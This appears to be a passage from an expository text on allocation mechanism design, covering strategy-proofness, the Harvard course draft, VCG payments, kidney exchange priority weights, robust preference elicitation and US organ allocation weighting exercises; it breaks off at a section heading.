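Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, makes every admission provisional until the end. In the first round, X holds pupil 1 and rejects pupil 2, while Y holds pupil 3. Pupil 2 then applies to Y, where she has higher priority than pupil 3, so Y releases pupil 3. Pupil 3 applies to X, which keeps pupil 1, and then to Z. Pupil 2 gets Y with an honest list. Listing X first did not hurt her chances at Y, because Y still considered her by priority when she applied.

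Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school assignment, gives fairness as a central reason for adopting strategy-proof mechanisms. Under immediate acceptance, families who understand the rules can do better than families who rank schools truthfully.

The guarantee depends on how many schools the form lets pupils list, a detail that administrators may regard as minor. If the form has room for only two schools and pupil 3 honestly lists Y and X, both reject her and she gets no school. She would have got Z by listing Y and Z. According to the survey, deferred acceptance stops being strategy-proof when lists are capped in this way, and in an experiment it cites, a cap made truthful lists less common.

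### When truthfulness requires a dictator

Pupils in the example care only about their own seat. Honest reports are harder to get when everyone shares one outcome. Suppose five people vote on which of three pantries should get a van load of food, and a tie goes to the pantry that comes first in the alphabet. Two people rank the pantries A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B get two votes each and A wins the tie. If the fifth person votes for B instead of C, B wins by three votes to two. The fifth person prefers B to A, so they gain by misreporting.

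A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that under every rule there are preferences for which somebody does better by reporting untruthfully, if at least three outcomes are possible, people may rank them in any order, and no single person dictates the result (Sandholm, *Automated Mechanism Design*). The theorem does not imply that people can gain this way in every vote, or that they will know how.

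Deferred acceptance escapes the theorem because pupils' preferences are not arbitrary. Each pupil is indifferent between any two assignments that give him or her the same school. Unfortunately, this escape mostly closes when people receive bundles. The main results use these conditions:

- A mechanism is nonbossy if nobody can change what another person receives without also changing what they receive themselves.
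- It is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- It satisfies citizen sovereignty if, roughly, it rules out no allocation in advance, whatever people report.
- It is neutral if renaming the items makes no difference.

In *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments*, Pápai (2001) proved that when indivisible items are assigned without payment, only sequential dictatorships are strategy-proof and nonbossy and satisfy citizen sovereignty. In a sequential dictatorship, one person takes their favourite bundle, then another takes their favourite from what is left, and so on. Earlier choices may determine who goes next. If the order is fixed in advance, the mechanism is a serial dictatorship. In the working paper, *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, she allowed an item's value to depend on what else a person receives, and concluded that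 only bossy mechanisms could avoid the result.

*Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations* (Hatfield, 2009) shows that sequential dictatorships are still the only mechanisms with the three properties in its title when preferences are simpler. The result applies when everyone receives a fixed number of items and preferences are responsive, which means that exchanging one item in a bundle for a better one always improves the bundle.

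Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, asked whether giving up efficiency would help. It helps very little.

| Result | What people receive | Preferences | Conditions besides strategy-proofness | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Satterthwaite | One shared outcome | Any ranking | At least three possible outcomes | Dictatorship |
| Pápai | Any number of items | Any ranking of bundles | Nonbossy, citizen sovereignty | Sequential dictatorship |
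| Hatfield | A fixed number of items | Responsive | Nonbossy, Pareto-optimal | Sequential dictatorship |
| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | Any number of items | Strict, including simple sums of item values | Nonbossy, neutral | Picking in a fixed order, with fixed quotas |

Quotas limit how much the early pickers can take, but they have to be set before anyone reports their preferences. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give the example of 1,000 items and five people, where the last to pick wants only five of the items. If the first four may each take two or more, they could take all five that she wants. To guarantee her one, the designers would have to limit the others to one item each, which leaves her with 996. This would be absurd if everyone valued all the items equally.

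Quotas also lead to waste. Suppose one person values three items at 11, 10 and 10, and another values them at 10, 1 and 1. The first person picks one item and the second gets the other two. The first takes the item worth 11, which leaves the second with a bundle worth 2. If they exchanged bundles, the first would have 20 and the second 10.

### What honesty cost at Harvard

A university could accept a dictatorship and draw the students' order by lot. Everyone would have the same chance of going first, and nobody would have a reason to misreport their preferences. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2010) used data from Harvard Business School to test whether students would be better off under this system.

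The school used a draft to allocate about 9,000 course seats to about 900 students each year. A computer picked one course at a time for each student from the student's ranked list, reversing the order of students after every round. Students could easily manipulate the draft by listing a popular course ahead of an unpopular favourite, which would still be available in a later round.

Harvard's administrators had surveyed students about their preferences before the allocation, so the researchers could compare the survey with the lists students submitted. They found that many students had manipulated their lists. They then calculated what would have happened if students had submitted honest lists, and what would have happened under a random serial dictatorship.

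| | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest lists | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, lists as submitted | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

A student who gets his or her top ten choices has an average rank of 5.5, the best possible. Strategic lists did harm, and after the draft 84% of students could still have taken part in mutually beneficial trades. The draft with strategic lists still did better than the strategy-proof alternative on both measures.

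Budish and Cantillon call the reason "callousness". Suppose Priya and Tom each need two of four courses, with one seat in each, and this time their preferences differ. Priya values courses A, B, C and D at 90, 42, 40 and 20 points, and Tom values them at 50, 90, 40 and 20. If Priya chooses first under a dictatorship, she takes A and B, even though B is Tom's favourite and is worth only two points more to her than C. She gets 132 points and he gets 60. If Tom chooses first, he gets 140 and she gets 60. Before the draw, Priya can expect 96 points and Tom 100. In a draft with honest lists, each gets their favourite whoever goes first, and each can expect 120.

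The comparison assumes that the survey answers are honest, an assumption the researchers defend at length, and its dictatorship figures come from a simulation. Average rank also treats the gap between a first and second choice as equal to the gap between a ninth and tenth. Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is strong enough that designers should not choose a mechanism for allocating bundles based on strategy-proofness alone.

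### Paying for honest answers

Payments are the classic way to avoid these impossibility results. Suppose three charities want a refrigerated lorry for a day, worth £80 to the first, £60 to the second and £30 to the third. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first charity wins, pays £60 and gains £20.

Nobody gains by misreporting, because a charity's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The first charity would still pay £60 if it bid more or slightly less, and if it bid below £60 it would lose a lorry it wanted at that price. The second charity could win by bidding £90, but it would pay £80 for a lorry worth £60 to it. If the winner paid its own bid, the first charity would try to bid just over £60, and if it misjudged the second charity's bid, the lorry could go to the charity that valued it less.

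The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to more complicated allocations. It charges each person for the loss their participation causes everyone else. In the lorry example, the winner deprives the second charity of £60 in value, and so pays £60.

According to Sandholm, the best-known payment mechanisms assume that people's value for an outcome does not depend on money, that they do not care what others pay, and that they are neutral about risk. These assumptions are doubtful for many allocation systems. For example, a small pantry may need the lorry badly but be unable to bid £60. VCG also maximises the total value that people report, which is not the objective of a charity that puts the neediest first. Payments are usually unacceptable where society has decided against selling kidneys or school places.

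Even where payments are acceptable, people may be unable to state their values in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines VCG payments with comparison queries. Its example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their use of heating or appliances.

The system asks each household K comparison queries, which it chooses to be as informative as possible. It estimates each household's costs from the answers, finds the allocation with the lowest total cost, and calculates VCG payments from the same estimates. If the estimates were perfect, the usual VCG argument would apply and nobody could gain by lying. Because they are not, a household might gain by lying, but with high probability the gain is provably no larger than an error that shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic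 terms. Asking four times as many queries roughly halves this error. The same error limits how much an honest household can lose by taking part.

The proof assumes that each household's cost is a weighted sum of known features and that honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a known amount of randomness. It also requires more than d(d+1)/2 queries per person, where d is the number of features. The food project has eight features, so it would need at least 37 queries per person.

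In the researchers' simulations, which used 1,000 queries per household, a household that exaggerated its costs gained up to 0.22 units of utility when the system paid households the costs they reported, and no more than 0.03 under VCG. This is encouraging, but few people would answer 1,000 questions. At 50 queries, close to the number participants in the food project answered, the error limit would be roughly four and a half times as large. Landolt and colleagues also analyse a version that repeats the process over many rounds, in which the average gain from lying approaches zero. This version would suit a grid better than a one-off allocation of school places.

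### Large markets

Some mechanisms are not strategy-proof but come close when many people take part. In an artificial market such as Course Match, a student can gain from misreporting only if the false report changes the prices. One report can change prices a great deal when there are two students, but it seldom has much effect when there are 1,000. A student who cannot affect prices does best by reporting honestly and letting the program buy the best affordable schedule.

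But some mechanisms do not become approximately truthful as the number of participants grows. Budish and Cantillon proved that the Harvard draft is manipulable even in a model with infinitely many students, where no single student affects when courses fill up. Students gain by knowing which courses are popular and using their early turns on those. Pupil 2's problem under immediate acceptance would also remain in a large city. Designers who rely on size should check how participants could gain by lying in their mechanism, and whether that opportunity disappears as numbers grow.

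Administrators can also give participants less guidance when a mechanism is only approximately truthful. They can tell students that lying is unlikely to help, but not that it never will.

### Letting people choose from a menu

A mechanism can also let people choose from a short menu and guarantee that their choice will be respected. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) analyses when this is worthwhile and which menus make it easy to answer truthfully.

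In one model, a designer divides tasks among people, such as a hospital assigning cases to doctors. The hospital knows how well each doctor handles each type of case but not which cases the doctors prefer. There are no payments, and each doctor has a right to keep their current workload. Offering doctors choices gives the hospital information about their preferences but less control over who handles which cases.

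The paper uses obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness that the economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. A mechanism meets it if the worst possible result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best possible result of any other choice. Deferred acceptance does not meet this standard. Pupil 3 could end up at Z with an honest list, but could get X by listing it first if the others happened not to want it. She has to reason through the whole procedure to see that honesty is still best. Valenzuela-Stookey notes that people in Li's laboratory experiments were more likely to choose their best strategy when the mechanism was obviously strategy-proof.

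Suppose a doctor now has five routine and five complex cases, and the hospital offers three options:

- keep the current workload;
- take on complex cases, dropping one routine case for each;
- give up complex cases, taking on two routine cases for each.

The hospital later decides how many exchanges to make in the direction the doctor chose, and it may make none. A doctor who finds a complex case less work than a routine one should choose the second option. One who finds it more work than two routine cases should choose the third, and anyone in between should keep the current workload. No doctor can want both exchanges. The worst outcome of an honest choice is the current workload, which is also the best outcome of any other choice.

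More generous terms can spoil this. Suppose the second option let doctors drop two routine cases for each complex case they took on, and the third let them give up a complex case by taking on only one extra routine case. A doctor who finds a complex case one and a half times as much work as a routine one would want both options. To choose between them, she would have to guess which exchange the hospital was more likely to make.

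Valenzuela-Stookey proved that, within a broad class of menu mechanisms, essentially all the obviously strategy-proof ones offer each person options that each move their workload in one direction from the status quo. The directions must differ enough that nobody wants two of them. With *I* types of task, nobody needs more than *I* + 1 options.

He also proved that choice is valuable in most cases. If everyone's possible preferences lie in the same bounded range and everyone currently does some of each task, a menu can improve on the status quo whenever people's preferences are uncertain and their performance differs. Offering two people a single exchange that would improve performance is enough to show this, because the designer gains if both accept and nothing changes if either refuses.

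These menus avoid dictatorship partly by ruling out some useful exchanges. For example, a doctor in the middle group might accept slightly different terms that the menu does not offer. The proof that answering truthfully is in doctors' interest also assumes that each extra case adds the same burden, which seems doubtful for a doctor's twentieth complex case. Even if that assumption failed, the hospital would do no worse than the status quo. The paper does not solve the difficult computational problem of finding the best menu.

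### People misreport even when it cannot help

Some people misreport their preferences even when they provably cannot gain by it. Researchers usually cannot detect this in the field, because they see only the reports. In an experiment, they can assign preferences to participants and see who departs from them. *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018) describes an online experiment with 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the strategy-proof system that matches graduates with hospital training posts. Some of the students misreported, although they had good reason to learn how such a system works.

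*The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Larroucau and Rios, who found that Chilean university applicants tended to leave programmes that were unlikely to admit them off their lists. They did this even when they had room to list more, so the cap on list length cannot explain it.

Confusion is the usual explanation for misreporting, but it may not be the only one. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) proposes that some students misreport on purpose to avoid disappointment. A student who ranks a very selective school first begins to hope for it, and a rejection then hurts more than never having applied. The paper cites experiments in which the same people chose good or bad strategies depending on the score the experimenter gave them. Confusion about the rules would not obviously depend on the score. If disappointment is the reason, explaining the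 mechanism more clearly will not change much.

Leaving out a hopeless choice may not harm the applicant, but it misleads anyone who reads the lists as a record of what people want. Suppose 200 pupils prefer school X to all others, but 120 leave it out because they expect a rejection. The records would show only 80 first choices, and a city that used those records to decide where to add seats would underestimate the demand for X. The bias is worst for the most selective schools. It may also differ between groups if pupils from some neighbourhoods are more pessimistic about their chances.

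Designers should therefore be cautious about what a missing item means. The order of schools on a list is probably better evidence, since an applicant who drops an unattainable school has no reason to rearrange the rest. A separate survey like Harvard's can also help, as long as people believe their answers will not affect what they get.

### When the judge stands to gain

People may also gain by misreporting their priority judgements, even though these are usually about other people. A charity that turns the judgements into weights changes who gets food, and some of the people it asks may run pantries.

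In the earlier pantry formula, the van goes to pantry B if λ, the weight on driving time, is below 0.03. Suppose the charity averages the weights given by five people, including B's manager. All five honestly favour 0.035, which sends the van to pantry A. If the manager answers as though driving time did not matter, the average falls to 0.028 and the van goes to B. The median would still be 0.035, so how the charity combines the answers affects how much a biased judge can change the result.

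The food project used invented recipients, but a manager can still answer strategically by favouring the ones that resemble his or her own pantry. A manager of a remote pantry in a poor area would then choose the needier recipient every time. These answers would look like those of someone who sincerely cares about need, so the charity could not detect the motive from the answers alone.

Sandholm describes a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator wants to give it to whichever spouse values it more, but has only their own reports to go on. Each spouse values the painting at 100 with a probability of 20% and at 2 otherwise. A computer searched for the best strategy-proof rule (one under which neither spouse can gain by lying) without payments or lotteries, and found none better than giving the painting to the husband whatever the couple reported.

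The expected total value rises from 21.6 to about 32.5 if honesty only has to be the best choice for a spouse who expects the other to be honest. Under the new rule, if only one spouse claims to care strongly about the painting, that spouse gets it. If neither does, they share it, and if both do, the arbitrator burns it. The risk of burning deters false claims. But the rule destroys the painting in the 4% of cases where both spouses care strongly about it, and it works only if the arbitrator has the probabilities right.

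A food charity could hardly throw away donations to get truthful answers from its pantries. It can instead ask volunteers, donors or residents who have no share in the outcome, but they know less about what the pantries need. It could also have managers describe the needs they see and have others answer the comparison queries. The managers could still exaggerate, so the charity would have to check their descriptions where it can.

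## Learning priority weights from judgements about others

People with no stake in an allocation can judge who should be served first, and designers can turn their judgements into weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) works through the whole procedure for kidney exchange, from choosing the attributes to simulating the finished program.

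In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible living donors trade donors with one another. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands all use algorithms to find the trades. Most exchanges give some transplants more weight than others. The American program considers factors such as which hospital registered a pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues say that committees often choose such weights opaquely. They wanted to derive the weights from people's judgements instead, and collected their data in 2016 and 2017.

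### How a kidney exchange finds its matches

The program represents the pool as a compatibility graph, in which each point is a patient and their donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a possible trade, in which each donor gives a kidney to the next patient and every patient in the loop gets one. Exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs because surgeons must do all the operations at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

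No donor can give two kidneys, so the selected loops and chains cannot share a pair. Let *c* be a loop or chain and w_c the total weight of its arrows. Let x_c be 1 if the program selects *c* and 0 if it does not. The program then has this problem to solve:

maximise Σ w_c x_c

so that, for every pair, the x_c of all the loops and chains containing that pair add up to at most 1.

This is an integer program, so its variables must be whole numbers. If every arrow has a weight of 1, the solution gives the most transplants possible. The problem is computationally hard once loops may contain three pairs, and people cannot solve it by hand for a large pool.

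Several solutions may have the same size. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both. Two patients get kidneys either way. Without weights, the choice between the two type B patients depends on details of the software, which are no better a basis for it than a priority judgement.

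### Choosing what may count

Freedman and colleagues first had to decide which patient attributes the weights could reflect. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person named four attributes that a kidney allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the American program already used, such as medical compatibility.

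| Category | People who said it ought to count | People who said it ought not to |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people seem able to control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health, unrelated to kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Three less popular categories also had more supporters than opponents. The researchers kept only the top three, because support dropped sharply after that.

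Open questions reduce the researchers' influence on the answers, but the answers also depend on what comes to mind. Few people mentioned criminal records, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked about them directly. The instructions also gave age as an example of an attribute, which probably explains part of its lead. The later stages could not correct these problems, because participants could no longer favour a patient with dependents.

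### Twenty-eight pairs of patients

The researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs.

A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single available kidney. Half of the participants saw the two patients in reverse order on the screen, in case position affected the answers. The survey produced 8,092 choices and took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per pair.

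| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
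| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Participants counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they did a past cancer. This may reflect a view about responsibility, a medical guess about which patient would do better, or both. The survey gave no prognosis for either condition, so it is impossible to distinguish between the two explanations from the answers.

The scenario also differed from the program's task. Participants read about an ordinary waiting list, where one kidney goes to one patient. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor, and choosing one patient can affect whether others in the same loop get a kidney.

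### From choices to scores

The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every profile has a score p, and the probability that a randomly selected participant chooses profile i over profile j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could set the highest score to 1.

They illustrate the model with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 judgements of each pair. Suppose 63 people choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for *a*, 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*.

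| Comparison | Observed share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64 |
| *a* over *c* | 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 |
| *b* over *c* | 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59 |

The fit is close but not exact because the model has only two free parameters to match three shares. In the model, the odds of *a* over *c* equal the odds of *a* over *b* multiplied by the odds of *b* over *c*. The observed odds are 63 to 37 (about 1.70) for *a* over *b* and 58 to 42 (about 1.38) for *b* over *c*. Their product is about 2.35, which gives *a* a 70% share over *c* instead of the observed 72%. The fitted scores spread this small discrepancy over all three comparisons.

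The Thurstone-Mosteller model is the main alternative. It gives each option an average value and assumes that a person's impression of that value varies around the average along a bell curve. The person chooses whichever option seems better at the moment. The probability of choosing i over j is then Φ(μ_i − μ_j), where μ is an option's average value on a suitable scale and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bradley-Terry has the same structure, with the logarithm of p in place of μ and a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The choice of model rarely matters when preferences are moderate. From the shares of 63% and 58%, Thurstone-Mosteller also predicts 70% for *a* over *c*. The two models differ more when one option is an overwhelming favourite, since Bradley-Terry leaves a larger chance that somebody will choose the other.

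Freedman and colleagues fitted two models to their data. The scores above come from the first, which estimates each profile's score separately. The second calculates the score from the profile's three attributes, multiplying it by a fixed factor for each drawback. This model needs only three numbers and could score profiles that nobody had compared.

The published table appears to list the second set of scores against the wrong profiles. It gives 0.291 to the young heavy drinker and 0.132 to the young patient with a past cancer. A young patient with both drawbacks should therefore score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038, but the table gives that score to the 70-year-old with neither. The numbers fit if the scores are listed by profile number and the profiles by popularity. Heavy drinking then multiplies the score by 0.132, past cancer by 0.291 and being 70 by 0.089, which agrees with participants'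 choices. The mistake did not affect the simulations, which used the separate scores, but a designer who copied the printed column would wrongly penalise past cancer more than heavy drinking.

### Why the weights only break ties

No survey question involved a choice between different numbers of patients, but the program would make such choices if it used the scores as ordinary weights. One patient with the top profile, which scores 1.000, would outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other profiles, whose scores total 0.483. It seems unlikely that many participants would let seven people go without a kidney to help one.

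Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose between solutions with the same number of transplants. Their program solves the problem twice:

1. It gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest number of patients who can receive kidneys, which it records as Q.
2. It adds the limit that at least Q patients must receive kidneys, replaces the weights with the profile scores, and solves the problem again.

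When the program can choose either a loop of three pairs or a loop of two, it always selects the loop of three, even if that leaves out the patient with the highest score in the pool.

This restriction is also a value judgement by the researchers. It gives the number of transplants absolute priority over everything the participants were asked about. Most people would probably accept that in a kidney exchange, but it is the same kind of choice as banning long drives instead of giving them a penalty.

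### What the weights changed

The researchers compared the ordinary program with the prioritising one by simulating five years of daily matching 20 times for each. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and each match had a 50% chance of leading to a transplant, because real matches often fall through.

Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary program matched every profile at roughly that rate, while the prioritising program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore have large effects, because ties are common in a pool like this one.

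The effects fell almost entirely on pairs that are hard to match because of their blood types. A patient with type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. There are too few trades for pairs with either disadvantage, so priority decides which of them get one. Other pairs matched at similar, high rates under both programs, so an average over all patients would hide most of the weights' effect. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this concentration of effects counts for or against prioritising.

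They also tested how much the size of the weights mattered. They replaced 1, 0.236, 0.103 and so on with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. Other weights that kept the order also made little difference.

This makes sense for ties, because if two solutions are identical except that one includes Ana and the other Ben, the program's choice depends only on which of them ranks higher. The size of the scores matters when solutions differ by several patients. Suppose one solution adds a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while another adds two patients with the second-highest profile. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second does under the evenly spaced ones (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases were evidently too rare in the simulations to affect the totals.

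The finding depends on using the weights only to break ties. Without that restriction, the evenly spaced weights would always favour two patients over one, while the original scores often would not. The finding also does not help with a weight like λ in the pantry formula, whose purpose is to set an exchange rate.

Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The study used only two patient ages, its participants may not represent the public, and people making these judgements should have expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer. The researchers would involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. They doubt that medical training helps much with some questions, such as how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

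### What a choice probability measures

The score of the top profile is more than four times the score of the next one, which means that about 81% of participants would choose the first patient over the second. This doesn't show that saving the first patient is four times as important, because a large majority can hold a preference that is only mild.

Suppose 100 people compare a patient aged 30 with one aged 31 who is otherwise identical. Each thinks the difference barely matters, but they have to choose, and all 100 choose the younger patient. The Bradley-Terry model would push the older patient's score towards zero. Now suppose 50 people feel strongly that a heavy drinker should wait and 50 feel just as strongly that he should not. The model would give both patients the same score, as it would if all 100 people were indifferent and split evenly.

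A choice probability reflects how many people lean each way and how consistently. A strong moral difference often produces a lopsided vote, so Freedman and colleagues reasonably assume that the right weights would rise with the scores, but they see no reason for the weights to be proportional to the scores. To measure importance, designers would need questions that include amounts, such as Conitzer's comparison of 100 patients of one type with 103 of another.

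### Choosing questions by their worst-case value

With eight profiles, the researchers could ask about every pair. Ten attributes with two values each would make 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs, so they could ask about only a few. In active elicitation, a program uses the answers so far to choose which questions to ask.

Suppose a stakeholder's λ is between 0 and 0.1. The program describes two pantries, one of which is 10 minutes further away and has a need score 0.5 higher. If the stakeholder chooses the more distant pantry, their λ is below 0.05, and if they choose the nearer one, it is above 0.05. The next question tests 0.025 or 0.075, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so its width after n answers is 0.1 / 2^n, or about 0.0008 after seven.

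If the program had to fix all seven questions in advance, its best option would be to space them evenly, which would leave a width of 0.0125. It would need 127 fixed questions to match the adaptive version.

A width of 0.0008 is more precise than anyone's judgement. When λ rises from 0.0400 to 0.0408, the extra driving that a 0.5 difference in need can justify falls by about 15 seconds, from 12.5 minutes, so people will answer the last few questions almost at random. A wrong answer early on does more damage. If someone whose λ is 0.04 answers the first question wrongly, the program rules out every value below 0.05, and no later answer can restore the right one.

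*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general method for decisions such as housing people who are homeless. In Los Angeles, over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which allocates the housing, told the researchers that its matching system did not serve any particular policy objective. Black people returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of white people. The officials found it much easier to choose between two policies than to state their full preferences.

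With this method, they do only the first. Researchers use past data to construct many possible allocation policies, which differ in fairness, efficiency and how easy they are to interpret. Each comparison query shows two policies and their results. The program keeps the set of all weights consistent with the answers so far. This set is an interval when there is one weight, as with λ, and a region with flat sides when there are several. Each answer removes part of the region, and the program doesn't need to estimate how likely each point in it is.

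The program then has to recommend a policy even though any of the remaining weights could be right. One cautious criterion is worst-case regret. A policy's regret is how far its score falls below that of the best available policy, according to the person's true weights. The program calculates the largest regret each policy could have under the remaining weights and recommends the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

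The two pantries from the first example show how the criterion affects the choice of question. If λ could be anything from 0 to 0.1, sending the van to pantry A risks a regret of up to 0.6, compared with 1.4 for pantry B. The program would therefore recommend A, but it can ask one question before deciding.

| λ the question tests | Answer | Recommendation | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
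| 0.05 | λ is lower | B | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | λ is higher | A | 0 |
| 0.03 | λ is lower | B | 0 |
| 0.03 | λ is higher | A | 0 |

The question at 0.05 halves the range, but the less helpful answer still leaves a possible regret of 0.4. The question at 0.03 divides the range unevenly but settles the decision whatever the answer. Vayanos and colleagues therefore choose the questions that lead to the best recommendation when the answers are as unhelpful as possible, whereas earlier methods mostly tried to shrink the set or make the estimates more precise. With two options, the ideal question is which one to choose. The method is useful when there are many candidate policies and the agency will answer only about ten questions.

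The program can choose questions one at a time or all at once. Adapting them to earlier answers gives better recommendations, and Vayanos and colleagues advise doing so where possible. A fixed list suits places without a computer and lets researchers compare different people's answers to the same questions. Both versions are hard to compute. For the fixed list, the problem grows exponentially with the number of questions. The adaptive version uses an approximation that plans a list of questions and revises the plan after each answer.

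The method allows for errors in the answers, up to a limit that the designers have to set. A mistaken answer then makes the result less precise but need not rule out the right weights. With a higher limit, the same ten answers rule out fewer possible weights.

In tests on synthetic data, the method did better than earlier ones on worst-case rank, regret and utility. That is encouraging, though it was built to optimise two of these. An agency that cared more about the typical case might prefer a method that uses probabilities, because planning for the worst case uses questions on preferences that hardly anybody holds. In the housing application, the method also learns the values of the agency's leadership, not those of the people waiting for a home. Better questions would make the weights reflect the leadership's values more accurately, but would not bring in the values of those waiting.

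### How the US transplant network asked for weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States, ran public exercises on priorities because it was redesigning those rules. The older rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The new approach, continuous distribution, gives each patient a composite score that adds up points for several attributes.

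Hard boundaries imply weights even if nobody has written them down. A presentation published by Optum Health Education (2022) describes an analysis of past lung allocation policy, which found that the distance between donor and recipient accounted for 81% of the weight.

The network held its first exercise, on lungs, in the summer of 2020, and *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. An exercise on kidneys ran from 27 January to 23 March 2022, with a parallel one on pancreases. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes the kidney exercise in detail.

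It used the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's method for decisions with several criteria. Participants compared eight attributes two at a time, again making 28 pairs. The attributes were medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biology that makes a patient hard to match, waiting time, ease of placing the kidney, and access for three groups (children, past organ donors, and liver recipients who later need a kidney). For each pair, participants said which attribute should count for more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

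Unlike the choices in the kidney exchange study, these answers show how much more important a participant considers one attribute than another, and the standard calculation treats them as ratios. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 against waiting time, waiting time 2 against ease of placement, and urgency 6 against ease of placement. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, which gives urgency 67% of the total. If the last answer is 4 instead of 6, no weights fit all three answers, and the method finds a compromise that gives urgency about 63%. The method's weakness is that a participant who selects 9 because the label reads "extremely important" may not mean that one attribute deserves nine times the weight of the other.

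The exercise described each attribute as a kind of patient. A patient who could no longer have dialysis represented urgency, and one a short drive from the donor's hospital represented ease of placement. Four days after the exercise opened, the network clarified the second description so that participants would assume the other patient was a long flight away. Some comments show that people had trouble judging one attribute at a time. One participant objected to comparing children with patients who were likely to survive for a long time, because children usually belong to both groups. Some participants suggested handling patients who could not have dialysis through an exceptions process instead of ranking them against everyone else.

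The exercise attracted 431 participants. The network had advertised it at 11 regional and 10 committee meetings, so the participants were a specialised group.

| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
| Patients (including recipients' relatives) | 10% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% |
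| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

Larkin warns that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey" and that the overall ratings lean towards the views of hospital professionals. The report therefore also gives ratings that count all six groups equally, and separate ratings from the network's kidney committee. Medical urgency ranked highest overall and ease of placement lowest, though the groups' weights differed.

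### From the exercise to the score

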